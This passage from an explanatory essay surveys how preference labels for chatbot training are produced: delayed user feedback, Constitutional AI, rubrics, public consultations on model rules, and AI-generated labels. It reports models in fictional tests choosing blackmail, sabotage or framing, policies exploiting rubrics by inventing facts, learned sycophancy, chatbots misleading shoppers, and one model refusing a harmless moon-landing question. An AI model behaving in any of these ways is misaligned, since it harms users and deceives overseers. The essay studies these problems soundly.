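where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest rewards possible at one step. As a share of the largest possible difference between the chatbots, this is $\gamma^{N+1}$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the judge could miss 31% after 10 steps but only 0.5% after 50. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the judge could still miss 60% after 50 steps. The more a developer cares about distant consequences, the longer it has to wait.

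But a longer wait makes it harder to tell which answers contributed to the user's judgment. Suppose a user receives 100 answers in a month, including one with bad tax advice, and then reports being fairly satisfied. If the developer rewards all 100 answers equally, it also rewards the bad advice.

Comparing many users would help, but the effect of one answer is small. Suppose a piece of bad advice lowers satisfaction at the end of the month by 0.1 on a ten-point scale, while everything else in people's lives makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 2. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, the developer needs about

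$$2 \times (1.96+0.84)^2 \times \left(\frac{2}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 6{,}300$$

users in each of two groups, and the result would cover only that one kind of advice. A month-long A/B test of two models is easier, because the effects of many answers add up, but it can't tell the developer which of those answers to reinforce.

The simulated shop avoids the problem because each conversation leads to one purchase that either meets the requirement or doesn't. A developer could simulate longer chains of events, such as a revised cover letter leading to an interview. The label would then depend on an AI model's guesses about employers, and someone would have to check those guesses against real applications.

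### From a principle to a label

A written rule lets a developer reward an answer that people may not enjoy. The best-known method is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022 and which uses a list of plain-language principles called a constitution. A model first uses the principles to criticise and rewrite its own answers. Then a model reads pairs of answers together with a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and picks the answer in each pair that fits the principle better. These picks become preference labels, and the rest of the process is ordinary RLHF.

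For the cover letter, a rule might favour the answer that identifies missing qualifications. The critical answer would then win even if most applicants preferred the praise. The label records a model's judgment of which answer follows the rule better, so it depends on the rule's wording and on the model that applies it.

*C3AI* (2025) cites earlier work in which a few general principles about the good of humanity produced fairly harmless assistants, while specific principles gave finer control. Rubrics are more specific still, because a developer can write one for each prompt. A rubric for the cover letter might give three points for noticing the missing payroll experience and one for improving the wording.

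A rubric is still an imperfect score that a policy can exploit. An answer could invent a qualification and still earn all four points if nobody thought to deduct points for that. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) warns about rubrics that stay fixed throughout training and proposes drawing new criteria from comparisons between answers.

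The main advantage of written rules is that people can read and dispute them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) contrasts this openness with the opaque choices of crowd workers. OpenAI researchers have also tried to recover rules from existing labels. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (2026), Sodhi, Li and colleagues describe a method that turns a reward model into a readable rubric, which could expose a learned bias such as sycophancy.

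However, a readable rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against developers' published rules. The most compliant, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 84% on Anthropic's constitution, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's rules, with lower scores on some important ones such as avoiding political manipulation.

### Writing rules with the public

Companies usually write these documents themselves. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for its model and lists several Claude models as authors. But in 2023 Anthropic tried a more public approach with the Collective Intelligence Project. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The sample matched the adult population on age,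 gender, income and region, but left out people who had never heard of generative AI.

The researchers started the vote with 21 statements of their own. Participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes. After the team removed duplicates, nonsense and rules that training couldn't implement, 275 statements remained. The software sorted voters into two groups with similar opinions, and the team scored each statement $s$ by multiplying the rates of agreement in the groups $g$:

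$$\text{consensus}(s) = \prod_g P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

A statement that 90% of each group supports scores 0.81. A statement supported by everyone in one group but only 70% of the other scores 0.70. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the first would get in. Either group could block a rule, but adding one required support from both. A minority too small to form its own group had little influence, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule.

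The team had chosen the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, as many as Anthropic's own. They then merged similar statements by hand and reworded each as an instruction for choosing between answers. Nobody asked the participants which rule should take priority when two conflicted, so the model had to resolve such conflicts itself.

About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public constitution put more weight on impartiality and on access for disabled people. The team trained one model on each constitution, keeping everything else the same. The two models scored almost equally on mathematics and general knowledge, and raters found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. On a test of social stereotypes, the model trained on the public constitution was less biased in all nine categories. It also explained the evidence that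 the moon landing was real when asked whether it was faked, while the standard model refused to answer.

The public model also matched Americans' political opinions less well, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give opinions. Declining is reasonable if the public wants an impartial chatbot, which suggests that matching public opinion is a poor test of whether a model follows the public's rules.

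Another consultation, *What are human values* (2024), asked 500 Americans which values should guide a chatbot's answers to divisive questions, such as requests for advice about abortion. About 89% felt well represented, and the same share thought the outcome was fair even if other participants didn't judge their value the wisest. These figures measure satisfaction with the process, not with any chatbot trained on its results.

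### OpenAI's consultation and its successor

In its 2025 announcement about GPT-4o, OpenAI also said it was exploring "democratic feedback" on ChatGPT's default behaviour. That August it published *Collective alignment*, a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the US. Participants ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices, without reading the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for its models. A model then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec.

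People agreed with that model about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A researcher and a reasoning model separately turned these disagreements into proposed rule changes. OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally, adopted some and set others aside, partly because of risks that participants hadn't been asked to consider, such as large-scale political manipulation. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the changes included new guidelines on political content.

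The 80% figure is weaker support for the rules than it looks. OpenAI chose the prompts, and the model that applied the Spec had itself learned from human preferences, so it may have interpreted vague rules in ways people tend to like. OpenAI acknowledges this and also that it didn't show participants the final proposals. The study changed the written rules, but unlike Anthropic's study, it didn't compare models trained with and without the changes.

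In January 2026 OpenAI released a dataset based on the same participants' reasons for their choices. For *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) had asked the participants to rate six criteria for each prompt, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and let them add their own. The cleaned dataset has 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. The full version keeps conflicting criteria, while the core version has up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt.

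In the full version, an answer that meets a criterion earns the criterion's average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated that criterion. A criterion with an average rating of 5 from 16 people contributes 5 × 2 = 10. A criterion that a participant writes and rates 8 contributes 8, because nobody else saw it.

The full list for a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal includes both "Include relevant Islamic context" and a request to leave out moral or religious commentary. The core list includes neither. To check the scores, the team had 982 people, most of them from the original study, rank new answers to 140 of the prompts. People preferred the higher-scoring answer in a little over 60% of individual comparisons. Scores from the full list matched the crowd's combined ranking on 75% of pairs, and scores from the core list matched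 it on 76%.

The core version predicts the crowd's ranking just as well, even though Hitzig and colleagues point out that it often reflects dominant perspectives. Checking agreement with the crowd can't show that minority views have disappeared, because the crowd's ranking has already averaged them out. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in this kind of consultation.

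### Training on reasons

Developers can also train a model on the reasons for its rules. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used fictional scenarios in which a model can reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to misbehave in similar situations lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also discussed the ethics of the choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

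The team got the same improvement from a much smaller dataset in which users faced the dilemmas and the assistant advised them. As the last step in making that data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. Training on the advice also carried over better to a broader set of tests than training on examples that closely resembled the original tests.

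In a separate experiment, the team trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Documents worked better for teaching a model what the constitution contains than the same information presented as a chat.

These effects are large, but the rewritten answers were probably better in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from including reasons and how much from good writing. The tests also had a clear wrong answer. Where people disagree about the right answer, a model trained this way learns the reasoning of whoever wrote the constitution.

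### Forty million pairs

In Constitutional AI, a model applies rules that people wrote. A developer can also ask a model which answer people would prefer, usually to match human labels at a lower cost. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Skywork AI did this on a very large scale in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and trained reward models on 26 million of them.

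Annotators first checked a small set of data carefully. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have code run before judging it. They could consult AI models, unlike the contractors dismissed for secretly using chatbots, but had to make the final decision themselves.

The team used these human-checked labels to guide AI labelling in eight rounds. In each round, they trained a reward model on AI labels and tested it on the human-checked ones. For each pair in the test, they then retrieved similar pairs from the unchecked data, taking more where the reward model did worse. If it gave the correct answer a probability $p$ above one half, they retrieved $8(1-p)$ pairs, rounded up, which is one pair when $p$ is 0.9 and four when it is 0.6. If it was wrong, they retrieved eight. The team gave several language models similar human-checked examples, had them label the new pairs, and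 combined their votes.

This stage produced about a million pairs. The remaining 25 million or so came from a second stage, which had no human annotators and used reward models to select which labels to keep. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the result averaged 79.3 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model listed, which had 70 billion parameters. On the benchmark of real human preferences, the new model scored 70.6 and the earlier one 64.2.

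The team therefore seems to have gotten a lot of use out of the human labels. But in the second stage, it kept a label without rechecking it if the label matched the reward model's prediction and the model's confidence was high enough. If the reward model was confidently wrong about some kind of answer, bad labels for those answers stayed in the data.

### Whether agreement makes AI labels a substitute

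The strongest recent case for AI labels comes from political science. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took 100 texts from each of 14 published studies. Thirteen AI models, 165 crowd workers and the three researchers, all PhD students, independently classified the texts by following written instructions. Except for one older model, the AI models agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. Crowd workers agreed with the researchers much less often.

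The AI models also disagreed most about the texts that divided people, and clearer instructions increased agreement among people and models alike. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a human label shouldn't automatically take precedence when a person and a model disagree. Their conclusion is convincing for tasks that involve applying a written definition, and it may extend to raters who only enforce a company's guidelines. GPT-5.5 helped write the instructions and was one of the models tested, which might have favoured the models, but the main findings held with the original instructions from three studies.

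Preference labels are different because two people can disagree about what they like and both be right. Suppose 70% of people prefer blunt advice on a cover letter and 30% prefer gentle advice. Two people chosen at random agree 58% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$). An AI labeller that always chooses blunt advice agrees with a random person 70% of the time. Its agreement rate is higher because it never chooses what the minority prefers.

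Training then enlarges the difference. A reward model trained on the human labels learns a reward gap of ln(70/30), or about 0.85, between the two kinds of advice. The AI labels are unanimous, so no finite gap fits them perfectly, and the gap keeps growing as long as training continues. A developer could have the AI choose gentle advice 30% of the time, but would need human data to know that 30% is the right figure.

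Some common checks can't detect this. Liang and colleagues compared their simulated customer with thirty real people in each of ten scenarios, and it chose the same shop as the majority every time. But a vote of 16 to 14 would have counted the same as 30 to 0.

Combining several judgments helps less when the raters make the same mistakes. If five raters are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority is right 94% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 80% of the time. Human raters share biases, but AI models trained on similar data may share more. In the work on Claude's misbehaviour, Kutasov and colleagues also tried using Anthropic's preference model to choose training examples. This worked less well than removing the examples in which the assistant misbehaved. They believe the preference model shared Claude's poor judgment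 about how to behave in those situations.

Nakamura and colleagues suggest sending people the cases where AI models disagree. This uses limited human time well, but it misses any error that all the models make, so people should also check a random sample of the cases where the models agree.

An AI rater that agreed perfectly with human raters would still repeat their mistakes. In the shopping experiments, simulated customers and real people both gave good ratings to chatbots that had misled them, because neither group had seen the product yet.
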